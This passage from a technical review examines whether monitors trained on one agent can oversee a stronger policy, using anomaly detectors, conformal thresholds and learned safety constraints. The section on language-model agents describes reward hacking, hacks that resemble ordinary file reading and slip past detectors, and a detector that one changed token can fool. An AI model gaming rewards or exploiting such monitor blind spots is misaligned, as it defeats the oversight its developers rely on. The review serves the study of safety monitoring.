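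They prove that this arrangement is optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. Suppose a strong check carries a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer a loss of 10, and rejecting a correct one a loss of 5. At a score of w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss above 0.9, rejecting has the lowest below 0.2, and calling the stronger checker has the lowest in between. A calibrated checker can still be useless. If 60% of all answers are correct and it scores every one of them 0.6, the system has to send them all to the stronger checker.

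Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as verdicts arrive. Whenever the stronger checker finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold changes as follows:

new threshold = old threshold + η(m − α) / q

Here α is the target miss rate, η sets the size of the adjustment, and m is 1 if the wrong answer scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target, and ignoring q, a wrong answer above the threshold raises the threshold 19 times as far as one below lowers it. The threshold therefore settles where about one in 20 wrong answers scores above it.

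The remaining term, q, is the probability that the system sends a case to the stronger checker. It is 1 for doubtful cases and small but never zero for confident ones, because the system also sends a random few of those. Without these random checks, a system that accepted nearly everything would get almost no evidence of its misses. Dividing by q weights each miss found to account for those that went unchecked. Liu and colleagues' robot monitor lacked this safeguard, since after the first round a person looked only when the monitor signaled for help.

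### Half the strong checks

Kiyani and colleagues tested the scheme on competition mathematics and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In the Sudoku test, GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat was the weaker checker, and a program that knew the solution was the stronger one. The targets in the table apply to both misses and false alarms, counted per proposed digit.

| Checking | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
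|---|---|---|
| Strong checker every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both checkers, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both checkers, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both checkers, 20% target | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap checker only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the system solved almost as many puzzles as it did with constant strong checking and used 46% fewer strong checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak checker's AUROC was 74%, compared with 88% on easy ones. On the hardest problems, the system reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, while constant strong checking reached 63.5% with 2.8.

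The stronger checker had the correct answers in both tests, and the scheme treats its verdicts as correct. A warehouse would have to rely on people, such as engineers who review recordings, and they may not recognise every hazard.

### An error that gets a confident pass

The guarantee on misses needs no assumption about where the cases come from, so it still holds when the policy changes. It keeps the miss rate below the target plus a margin that shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. If 5% of confident cases go to the stronger checker, η is 0.05 and the guarantee must hold with 95% probability, the margin is 51 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and about 4 points after 100,000. The margin is cautious, since measured error rates in the experiments were much closer to their targets than this. But if one lift in 1,000 is hazardous, a warehouse would need 100 million lifts to reach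 the 4-point margin.

The scheme works worst when the weak checker gives a wrong answer a high score. *Hard2Verify* contains errors that a checker passed. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The checker, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, marked the step correct without mentioning the error.

Suppose the weaker checker in the warehouse gives fast swings across the walkway a score of 0.95, and the upper threshold is 0.9. The system accepts these swings without review, except for the random 5%. On average, 19 hazardous swings would pass before the stronger checker reviewed one.

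Even then, the threshold might not move far enough. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the average over all cases, because the decision to escalate depends only on the weak check's score. If fast swings make up five of every 100 hazardous lifts, the system can miss all of them and still meet a 5% target. Raising the threshold above 0.95 would catch them, but would also send every safe lift with a score between 0.9 and 0.95 to the engineers.

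## Does unfamiliar behaviour mean danger?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, a member of the DeepMind team in Seoul, who recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

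An anomaly alarm built on human games would probably have gone off at move 37 and at Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. Google gave move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it won Lee that game. Such moves need not be very rare in ordinary play either. A Go board has 361 points, so if a model of human play is accurate, moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less can together make up as much as 3.6% of human moves. The alarm could then go off about seven times in a normal 200-move game between two people.

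Poker is a harder case, because experts already thought the unusual action was bad. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet about $10,000 where a person would have bet $100. Noam Brown, who led the work, told an interviewer that strong players had long ignored these "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who go all in for no reason. A monitor trained on human games might have learned, correctly, that overbets were usually mistakes. Libratus made them work by choosing the right moments and the right mix of hands, so whether an overbet was a mistake depended on the policy making it.

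Better play can be riskier, though. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most on average, while human experts tend to keep a margin against bad outcomes. Diplodocus, a 2022 program for the board game Diplomacy, played Germany as a naval power and left its border with France weakly defended. Most opponents did not attack, and it did very well. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, adopted some of its habits but not this opening, because he was afraid of throwing away a good game. Likewise, a warehouse policy that lifts two boxes at once might move more boxes per hour but also drop more.

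### Novel moves before and after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how the link between novelty and quality changed in Go. They collected 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game. To build an index of quality, they used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice.

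Before superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017, novel moves scored 0.608 points lower on this index than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards the gap fell by 0.515 points to 0.093, as familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1.

An alarm that flagged novel moves would therefore have given some warning of poor play in 2010 but very little in 2020. The rules of Go were the same, but players were now learning from the programs. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, so the players were not simply copying. These figures are averages, however, and don't show whether the rare disastrous move was still more common among novel moves than among familiar ones.

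### Nine scores for robots

A robot dropping an object is a clearer sign of failure than a lower chance of winning a game. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested nine one-class scores, including the density score from their own monitor, FAIL-Detect, on robots trained by imitation.

| Score | When it rises |
|---|---|
| logpZO | The observation corresponds to improbable random noise |
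| lopO | The observation itself is improbable under a density model |
| NatPN | The training data hold little evidence about this type of observation |
| DER | The training data hold little evidence about which action to expect |
| RND (random network distillation) | A trained network fails to match a fixed random one |
| CFM | The path that turns the observation into noise bends |
| SPARC | The planned actions are jerky |
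| STAC (Agia's consistency score) | Successive plans disagree |
| PCA-kmeans | The observation is far from all 64 clusters of training observations |

STAC kept its own single threshold, but the threshold for every other score varied during the run. At each moment, it was the average score of earlier successful runs at the same point, plus a margin. Xu and colleagues set the margin by conformal calibration, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs.

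The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can to a bin, and assembling a frame with several parts. A real two-armed robot also folded a towel twice and pushed it into a corner, or stood a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. A run counted as a detected failure if the score crossed the threshold at any time.

With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A balanced accuracy of 76% means that the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 48 percentage points, so the monitor might miss 24% of failures and flag 24% of successes, or miss 43% and flag 5%. These averages somewhat overstate the performance a developer could expect, because a developer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best. Even the most consistent score, logpZO, ranked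 in the top three in only 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation.

In the runs that Xu and colleagues illustrate, the logpZO score did jump when the nut slipped from the gripper, when the hammer fell between the two arms, or when the robot failed to make a fold. When a policy works in familiar surroundings, unfamiliar observations are evidence of failure, though far from conclusive.

### A bumped camera and a crumpled towel

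Xu and colleagues then raised one camera by 10 centimetres partway through each simulated run, as if someone had bumped it. The policies' success rate fell from 85% to 63% on the hammer task and from 77% to 53% on the assembly task. Thresholds set on runs without the bump still worked well.

The real-robot tests included unfamiliar starting conditions. In some runs the towel was crumpled and had a blue spatula next to it. In others the robot had to use a green towel for the spill, when it had only seen white and grey ones. The robot still succeeded in 58% of the crumpled-towel runs, and in 52% or 76% of the green-towel runs, depending on the policy. With thresholds from the familiar conditions, most scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. A monitor that flags every run has a miss rate of zero, but the operator can't use it to tell failures from successes.

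Xu and colleagues think the difference lies in how the successful runs looked. Their real policies were more sensitive to the new starting conditions than the simulated ones were to the bump. Even when the robot succeeded, it often moved slowly or jerkily, and its scores were higher than in ordinary successes. Another possible reason is that some of the learned scores depended less on the images than on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, which don't change when a camera is raised.

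Sample size may have contributed too. For one type of policy, Xu and colleagues had at least 523 successful simulated runs to set the margin on each task. On the real robots they had 12 to 23, and a 5% guarantee needs at least 19. A small sample can make a threshold somewhat too low, but it is unlikely to explain why a monitor would flag almost every success.

They also tried setting thresholds from successes under the changed conditions, which improved results on the real robots. Like any recalibration, this requires verified successes from those conditions.

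Xu and colleagues suggest that the slow, jerky successes should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot folding towels, but it changes the alarm's meaning from "the robot is failing" to "the robot is working less well than before". Counting them as failures would also help little with a stronger policy. The two-box lift is unfamiliar because it is faster and more skilful, and these experiments include no successes that are unfamiliar for that reason.

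### Screws on the soldering bench

A fly landing on a workbench is an anomaly but not a failure. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built a monitor called FIDeL around this distinction. It works in three steps:

1. It divides each camera image into patches and compares them with images from expert demonstrations. The score is the lowest total cost of matching the current patches to those at any one moment of the demonstrations. Because the monitor looks for the best moment, a robot that is merely slow doesn't score as abnormal.
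2. It compares each patch with a threshold for that place and moment, again from conformal calibration, and flags the image if enough patches are over their thresholds.
3. It passes flagged images to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. The model receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the unusual areas. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

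Rolland and colleagues tested this on BotFails, their collection of recordings of a person steering a robot arm through ten household and industrial tasks. They also tested it on a soldering task that a policy trained by imitation carried out by itself. They labelled every image twice, once for anomalies and once for failures. The harmless anomalies included stray screws on the bench and a person walking past in the background, while the failures included a dropped soldering iron and a spilled cup.

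Even detecting anomalies of any kind was hard. The first step's per-image AUROC was 86.7% on the soldering task but only 70.5% on BotFails, compared with 82.6% and 65.2%, respectively, for FAIL-Detect's logpZO score.

When Rolland and colleagues switched from the anomaly labels to the failure labels, the true negative rate on the soldering task fell by 23 points. The monitor's alarms were exactly the same as before. Images of stray screws that it had been right to flag as anomalies now counted as false alarms. If h is the share of failure-free images that contain a harmless anomaly, then

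fall in true negative rate = h × (rate on ordinary images − rate on harmless anomalies)

The bracket can't be larger than 1, so h must be at least 23%. The soldering recordings therefore contained many harmless anomalies, and the fall would be smaller in a factory with fewer of them. A new policy could cause a much larger fall. If almost everything the policy does differs from the demonstrations, h is close to 1, and the monitor may flag nearly every safe image.

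With the vision-language filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and 25.2% of those that didn't. The filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't recover a failure that the earlier steps missed. In a soldering episode illustrated by Rolland and colleagues, it also cancelled a few correct alarms. False alarms on one in four failure-free images are still a lot for a robot that produces several images a second. Operators would need a further rule, such as acting only when an alarm persists. The study gives no error rates per episode.

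The filter can use general knowledge, such as the fact that a person walking past doesn't affect a solder joint, but this may not be enough to judge a new strategy. A picture of an arm holding two boxes may not show whether the grip will hold, because that depends on weight and friction. Rolland and colleagues also warn that FIDeL may overlook steps done in the wrong order, such as buttons pressed out of sequence, since each image can look normal by itself.

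### Distance from a trusted policy

In both robot studies, either people steered the robot or its policy had learned by imitating people. An older experiment, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), used policies that had become more capable through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes with nine rewards that only roughly matched what a designer would want. One policy controlled a car joining a simulated highway. Its designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. With small networks, the car merged and slowed the traffic a little. With larger ones, it stopped on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but meant that the car's passengers never reached their destination.

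Greater capability lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. In one of the other four, Pan and colleagues rewarded a policy in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks typically flew more skilfully and also scored more points in the game itself. The rewards were flawed by design, so these results don't show how often new abilities cause harm in general. They do show that a larger network lowered the true reward in some cases and not in others.

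Pan and colleagues then built a test called Polynomaly, in which a detector has to pick out the harmful policies without seeing the true reward. The detector gets a trusted policy, usually a small network that performs acceptably. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the unknown policy's probabilities for each action, P, with those the trusted policy would give in the same state, Q. One measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

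JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over actions drawn from P. The divergence is zero if the two policies choose each action with the same probability, and largest if they never choose the same action. Each policy's score is its mean divergence over the runs. Another detector used the Hellinger distance, a similar measure, and took the range of its values instead of the mean.

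One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward and left out the unclear cases. The table gives AUROC per policy.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Acceptable policies | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 3 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 7 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
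| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 16 | 7 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID restrictions, political cost ignored | 7 | 6 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The AUROC below 50% on the COVID task means that, in more than half of the pairs of one acceptable and one problematic policy, the acceptable policy differed more from the trusted one. In a large enough sample, this would be evidence that the more unfamiliar policies were better, and reversing the score would improve the detector. But this sample is far too small to show that. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, and the detector ranked 19 correctly, two short of half. Even if the scores were unrelated to the labels, AUROC would fall outside the range of roughly 33% to 67% about a third of the time.

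The high figures are uncertain for the same reason. The bottleneck task had only three acceptable policies, so each is in a third of the pairs behind the 88.9%. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score across all thresholds. For the ten policies in the table's first row, every detector they tried had a best score of 0.824, which is what a detector would get by flagging all ten.

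The COVID results also depended heavily on how the detector summarised the differences. It reached 88.1% on the same 13 policies when it used the range of the Hellinger distance. The larger COVID policies tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. A policy that acts normally most of the time and very differently at a few important moments will have a small mean difference and a wide range, which may be why the range worked better. But the range came close to chance on one of the traffic tasks, and developers who can't see the true reward can't know which measure suits their policy.

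### A detector that learned from labelled hacks

Some recent monitors for language-model agents are trained to recognise harmful behaviour instead of measuring distance from a trusted policy. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to recognise reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded attempts by three AI models at command-line tasks. In the hacking attempts, the agents had been told to hack. Another model then rewrote the agents' messages to hide this, and Belenky and colleagues discarded about a third of the rewritten attempts because traces of the instructions remained.

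Their detector reached an AUROC of 94.7% on 690 attempts at tasks it had not seen. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the attempts without a hack, it caught 83.0% of the hacks. These figures aren't directly comparable to Polynomaly's, which are for whole policies rather than single attempts. The detector also had thousands of labelled examples, while Polynomaly's detectors had none.

Much of its success came from reading what the agents wrote about their plans.

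| What the detector could read | AUROC | Hacks caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.7% | 83.0% |
| Commands and their output, after training on everything | 62.1% | 8.5% |
| Commands and their output, after training on these alone | 76.3% | 22.8% |

The retrained version caught hacks mainly when the agent ran conspicuous commands, such as searching for the program that would check its answer. The hacks it missed consisted largely of listing and reading files, which honest agents do all the time. An anomaly alarm would also struggle with these hacks, because they look familiar despite being harmful.

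The recordings also contain something close to harmless novelty. In 248 of the test attempts, the agent was told to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking. Its messages may discuss cheating at length without any cheating taking place. When Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge attempts like these, the median suspicion score was 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for agents that had never been told to hack. They considered the high scores reasonable and left these attempts out when they measured the judge's accuracy. For an operator who wants to know whether a hack took place, however, the high scores are false alarms.

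Their own detector did better, with an AUROC of 96.5% without these attempts and 94.7% with them. All the recordings came from the same three models, so it is unknown whether the detector would do as well on agents from other developers. It is also easy to fool. In one artificial sequence, changing a single token raised its estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 87.7%.

### Comparing equally unfamiliar episodes

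A monitor can do well on an ordinary test just by responding to novelty, if most of the safe cases in the test are familiar and most of the hazardous ones are new. To find out whether it can recognise danger in a stronger policy, researchers would have to compare harmless and harmful behaviour that is equally far from the source policy. None of these studies did so. For the warehouse arm, the test could go like this:

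1. Train a monitor on the operators, then run several stronger policies in a simulator that records which episodes end in harm.
2. Measure how far each episode is from the operators' behaviour, using a measure that the monitor doesn't use.
3. Pair each hazardous episode with a safe one at nearly the same distance.
4. Count how often the monitor gives the hazardous episode the higher score.

A monitor that responds only to this distance would be right in about half the pairs, even if its AUROC on an ordinary test were 95%. One that detects danger would do better. Researchers should repeat the matching with a second measure of distance, because the choice of measure made so much difference in Polynomaly. They would also need a fair number of pairs, because with 100, a monitor that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%.

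The episodes from the first two steps would also show how the share of hazardous episodes changes with distance, before any matching. If that share rises steeply, an anomaly alarm is useful even though it can't tell a good two-box lift from a bad one. If the share stays flat, much as novel and familiar Go moves differed little in quality after 2017, the alarm only creates work for the people who check it.

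The test needs a simulator because a real arm would take months to produce 100 hazardous episodes. Researchers could try a rough version now with BotFails, since its labels already separate harmless anomalies from failures. But a person steered the arm in those recordings, and the harmless anomalies Rolland and colleagues describe are things like passers-by and stray objects. The test for a stronger policy needs equally unfamiliar lifts, some that hold and some that drop the box.

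## Does a rule learned from one agent fit an agent with different abilities?

Suppose engineers train a monitor on recordings of one vehicle approaching walls and stopping in time, then use it to watch another that brakes at a different rate. A vehicle braking at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s, a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres, and one braking at 8 m/s² needs 25.

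A monitor trained on the vehicle with weak brakes learns that the minimum safe distance at this speed is 50 metres. It raises an alarm when the vehicle with strong brakes is 30 metres from a wall, although that vehicle can stop with 5 metres to spare. A monitor trained on the vehicle with strong brakes learns a minimum of 25 metres. It raises no alarm when the vehicle with weak brakes is 40 metres from the wall, although a crash is already unavoidable. When the alarm sounds at 25 metres, full braking can only reduce the impact speed to about 14 m/s.

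For both vehicles, the failure set, meaning the states in which the harm has already happened, is contact with the wall. The backward reachable tube is larger. It contains every state from which a given agent, even with the best possible actions, cannot guarantee avoiding the failure set under worst-case disturbances such as wind. At 20 m/s, however, the tube begins 50 metres from the wall for one vehicle and 25 metres for the other. The Pong Blocker did not have this problem because all the agents it monitored moved the same paddle.

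### What safe recordings cannot reveal

Inverse constraint learning infers what is forbidden from what a safe expert avoids. Qadri and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, it recovers the expert's backward reachable tube rather than the failure set.

The proof starts with a lemma about two rules, "never touch the wall" and "never enter the tube". An agent that enters its tube can't be sure of avoiding the wall, so an agent that reliably obeys the first rule also obeys the second. The wall lies inside the tube, so an agent that stays out of the tube never touches the wall. The best policy is therefore the same under both rules, so recordings of it can't show which rule the expert had in mind.

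The theorem covers one round of learning on one task. The expert and the learner both receive a bonus for varied behaviour, so each occasionally tries everything its rules allow.

1. Train a learner with no ban at all. Since nothing is off limits, it visits every state with some probability.
2. Compare it with the expert, which never enters the tube but visits every state outside it with some probability.
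3. Train a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state s the score

c(s) = log[ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. Inside the tube the expert's share is zero, so the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

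The result depends on perfect optimisation and on an expert that visits every safe state. If the driver of the vehicle with weak brakes always slows down 70 metres from the wall, the expert's share is also zero at 60 metres, and the method marks that safe state as forbidden. Pooling demonstrations from many tasks relaxes this requirement, but the tasks must still share the same ban and dynamics (how the agent's actions change its state).

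Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, simulated a robot that could stop instantly, so its tube was no larger than the obstacle it had to avoid. The expert's recordings were concentrated around that obstacle. The learned constraint marked the obstacle as forbidden, but also the open space far from it, where the recordings gave little coverage.

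### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars had a normal speed of 0.6. The agile car could raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5, and the less agile car by up to 0.7, with the same limits on how fast each could turn. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can therefore back away at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance can push it forward. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away early.

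The researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals. They ran inverse constraint learning separately on each car's data. For comparison, they also computed each car's true tube on a grid of 8 million states.

For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the true tube. It stayed close to the obstacle for the agile car and spread further out for the less agile one. Qadri and colleagues think the difference between the tube and the failure set had gone unnoticed because earlier studies often used agile agents, for which the two are almost the same. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations didn't cover.

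The experiment supports the claim that a learned constraint depends on the agent that supplied the data, but it did not use one car's constraint to monitor the other.

A learned tube can be a poor safeguard even for the original agent. Yang and Sibai used one to train safety filters. A simulated car hit its obstacle in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% when the filter was trained on correct labels. For a small simulated drone, which has six state variables instead of the car's three, the figures were 17.1% and 1.5%. A slower training procedure reduced the 17.1% to 9.3%. The results also depended heavily on the score at which they counted a state as forbidden.

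### Training under a rule and being watched by it

Qadri and colleagues also analyse, mathematically rather than by experiment, what happens when developers train a new policy under a constraint learned from an agent with different abilities.

If the source agent was less agile, the new policy is safe but overcautious, because it has to avoid states it could have handled. The vehicle with strong brakes would learn to start slowing down 50 metres from the wall, twice the distance it needs.

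If the source agent was so agile that its tube (the states from which it could not avoid failure) was just the failure set, the new policy loses nothing by using the rule learned from it. The rule tells the vehicle with weak brakes only that it must not touch the wall, and the vehicle learns in training that it has to brake at 50 metres to avoid doing so.

A moderately agile source can make a less agile agent overcautious too, because the new policy must avoid every state from which it might end up in the source's tube. This doesn't happen with the braking vehicles, because the one with weak brakes can stay out of the other's tube by braking at its own stopping distance, 50 metres from the wall. In a more complicated manoeuvre, the less agile agent might have to avoid some states from which it could have escaped.

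In all these cases the new policy can adapt to the constraint during training, as the Point robot could under the Ant's constraint. A runtime alarm monitors a finished policy, which can't adapt, so an alarm taken from a more agile agent may come too late, even though the same constraint would have been harmless or even ideal in training. Qadri and colleagues don't discuss alarms, but this follows from the sizes of the tubes.

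A monitor can raise both false and late alarms about a stronger policy, because the policy can recover from more situations overall and still be less able in some respects. When the warehouse policy lifts two boxes, its grip may be better than the operators', but the arm has more mass to stop. If the moving mass doubles and the motors can exert only the same braking force, the stopping distance doubles. A monitor trained on the operators could then raise a false alarm about the grip and a late one about the swing. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* lists payload among the details that developers must check again before they reuse a spatial safety rule on another robot.

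### Will this policy fail, or would every policy fail?

The warehouse company may also replace the policy while keeping the arm and its loads the same. Whether the monitor's judgements should change depends on which kind of risk it estimates. Policy-specific risk is the chance that the current policy will fail if it carries on from here. Policy-independent risk is the chance of failure if the agent takes the safest available actions from now on.

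*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) gives a simple formal version. Let b^π(s, a) be 1 if taking action a in state s and then following policy π leads to failure, and 0 if it doesn't. The policy-independent value is the lowest that any policy achieves:

b\*(s, a) = min over π of b^π(s, a)

Suppose the vehicle with strong brakes is 30 metres from the wall, and its policy brakes in time in 60% of such cases, so the policy-specific risk is 40%. If a new policy always brakes in time, this risk drops to zero. The policy-independent risk is zero under both policies, because the strong brakes can stop the vehicle from that distance. With weak brakes, both risks are 100% at 30 metres, whatever the policy.

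Policy-specific risk can never be lower than policy-independent risk. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same relation in terms of regions. Each policy has a region of states from which it stays safe, and this region lies within the largest one that any policy could achieve. Improving a policy can enlarge its region, but the largest possible region changes only if the agent's body or surroundings change.

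A safety critic is a network that learns to estimate one of these risks. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to estimate policy-specific risk, using the relation

R(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × the average of R(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy takes there, and γ is slightly below 1, so distant failures count for less. With γ at 0.9, a guaranteed failure ten steps away scores 0.35. The formula depends on the policy through a′. If the critic always used the safest action in place of a′, its risk estimate would not depend on the policy.

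Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a policy acts almost at random early in training, so even a careful action often comes just before a reckless one. A critic trained on such data may rate the careful action as dangerous. They therefore trained the critic on recent runs in which it had blocked the policy's riskiest actions.

They then used the critic to restrict policies learning harder tasks. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time during learning, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops but could be too cautious, and the policy did worse than one trained without it. Their safety guarantee assumes that the earlier training covered every state and action the new policy tries, which is unlikely to hold for a stronger policy.

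The critic in *CrossSafe*, which Tabbara and colleagues tested on unfamiliar robots, is meant to estimate risk independently of the policy being overseen. It counts a state as unsafe only if every policy would eventually fail from there. In practice, a second network has to learn the safest actions, so the estimate depends on how safe the actions it finds are. If the overseen policy can avoid failure better than that network can, the critic will overestimate the danger.

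If the arm stays the same, measuring risk independently of the policy seems to favour reusing the monitor. A backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the arm can no longer avoid failure, depends on the arm's motors and brakes, not on who controls it, so it should be the same for the operators and the new policy. But a monitor can learn the tube from recordings only if the operators visited every safe state, and they never lifted two boxes at once.

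An alarm based on policy-independent risk can also sound too late for a person to act on. Even if a careless policy is driving towards the wall, the alarm sounds only when full braking must begin. That may be early enough for an automatic brake, but if a supervisor takes one second to react, the vehicle travels another 20 metres. With strong brakes, the alarm would then have to sound 45 metres from the wall instead of 25.

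### A filter that assumes the wrong grip

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured what happens when a safety filter is wrong about an agent's abilities. The filter keeps a simulated car on a track by changing the controller's steering or power when necessary. It judges which states the car can recover from using an assumed friction coefficient, a measure of tyre grip. They varied the true and assumed grip independently over the same nine values and ran 30 trials of each of the 81 combinations. The controller was deliberately too aggressive, and without the filter it left the track in every trial.

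When the assumed grip was correct, the car stayed on the track in every trial. An error of 0.1 in either direction did little harm. With a true grip of 0.92, the car left the track in 40% of trials when the assumed value was 0.2 too low and in 43% when it was 0.2 too high. With errors of 0.3, it left the track in about 90%.

A filter that assumed the car had more grip than it did intervened too rarely, like the alarm that sounds too late for weak brakes. A filter that assumed too little grip intervened more often, but its own corrections could take the car off the track. A passive alarm with the same error would give false alarms but would not cause such a crash.

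On slippery ground, overestimating grip was worse than underestimating it. With a true grip of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials when the filter used a value of 0.92, but in only 17% when it used 0.52. If braking force is proportional to grip, the car needs 28% more distance to stop at 0.72 than at 0.92.

### Experts with varied abilities

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from agents with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. This should remove states that are dangerous for only some agents, leaving something close to the failure set.

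When one agent is better than the others in every respect, the remedy yields only that agent's constraint. At 20 m/s, the states that both braking vehicles must avoid are those less than 25 metres from the wall, which is the tube of the vehicle with strong brakes. Adding more vehicles with weaker brakes wouldn't change this. The combined constraint would still be too cautious for a policy more able than every available expert. It shrinks further only if the experts have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that turns well.

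Combining constraints this way also adds up their misses, because a state drops out of the ban if any one constraint wrongly permits it. If three learned constraints each miss 5% of the failure set, and their errors are independent, the combined constraint misses about 14%. Even with a perfect failure set, engineers would still have to work out the new agent's tube from it before they could use it as an alarm.

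The theory of learning rewards suggests that variety among experts helps only under certain conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two experts who pursue the same reward in settings with different dynamics. Comparing the experts gives one equation for each state and action, in which the unknowns are the long-term values each expert assigns to the states. The reward is determined, up to a constant, if and only if these equations leave a single degree of freedom.

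They also prove that no number of experts is enough if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. Another example would be a worker who crosses the warehouse at fixed times, whatever the arm does. These results concern rewards, not bans. A reward that isn't fully determined can also sometimes still produce the right behaviour in a new setting.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that infers a ban shared by experts with different preferences, and tests it in a simulated grid world. Expert drivers who prefer different routes may cover more of the safe states, but if their cars all have the same brakes, their recordings still reflect the same stopping distance.

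### Separating the task from the ban

A learned constraint can also contain traces of the expert's task. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove them by splitting the reward that explains the expert's behaviour into two parts:

total reward = task reward + constraint reward

The method looks for the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and treats the rest as the constraint. Developers can then add the constraint to a new task reward and train a new policy. They have to choose in advance which features the task reward may use, such as the positions of a tray and its goal, so the split depends partly on their judgement.

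In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The method learned this constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. With new objects, policies trained under the learned constraint succeeded in up to 89.1% of episodes, far more than with five other methods. Some of those methods had done about as well as this one with the original object and similar starting points and goals, which suggests that their constraints included parts of the original task. A real robot arm also carried a T-shaped object after learning the constraint from a bar.

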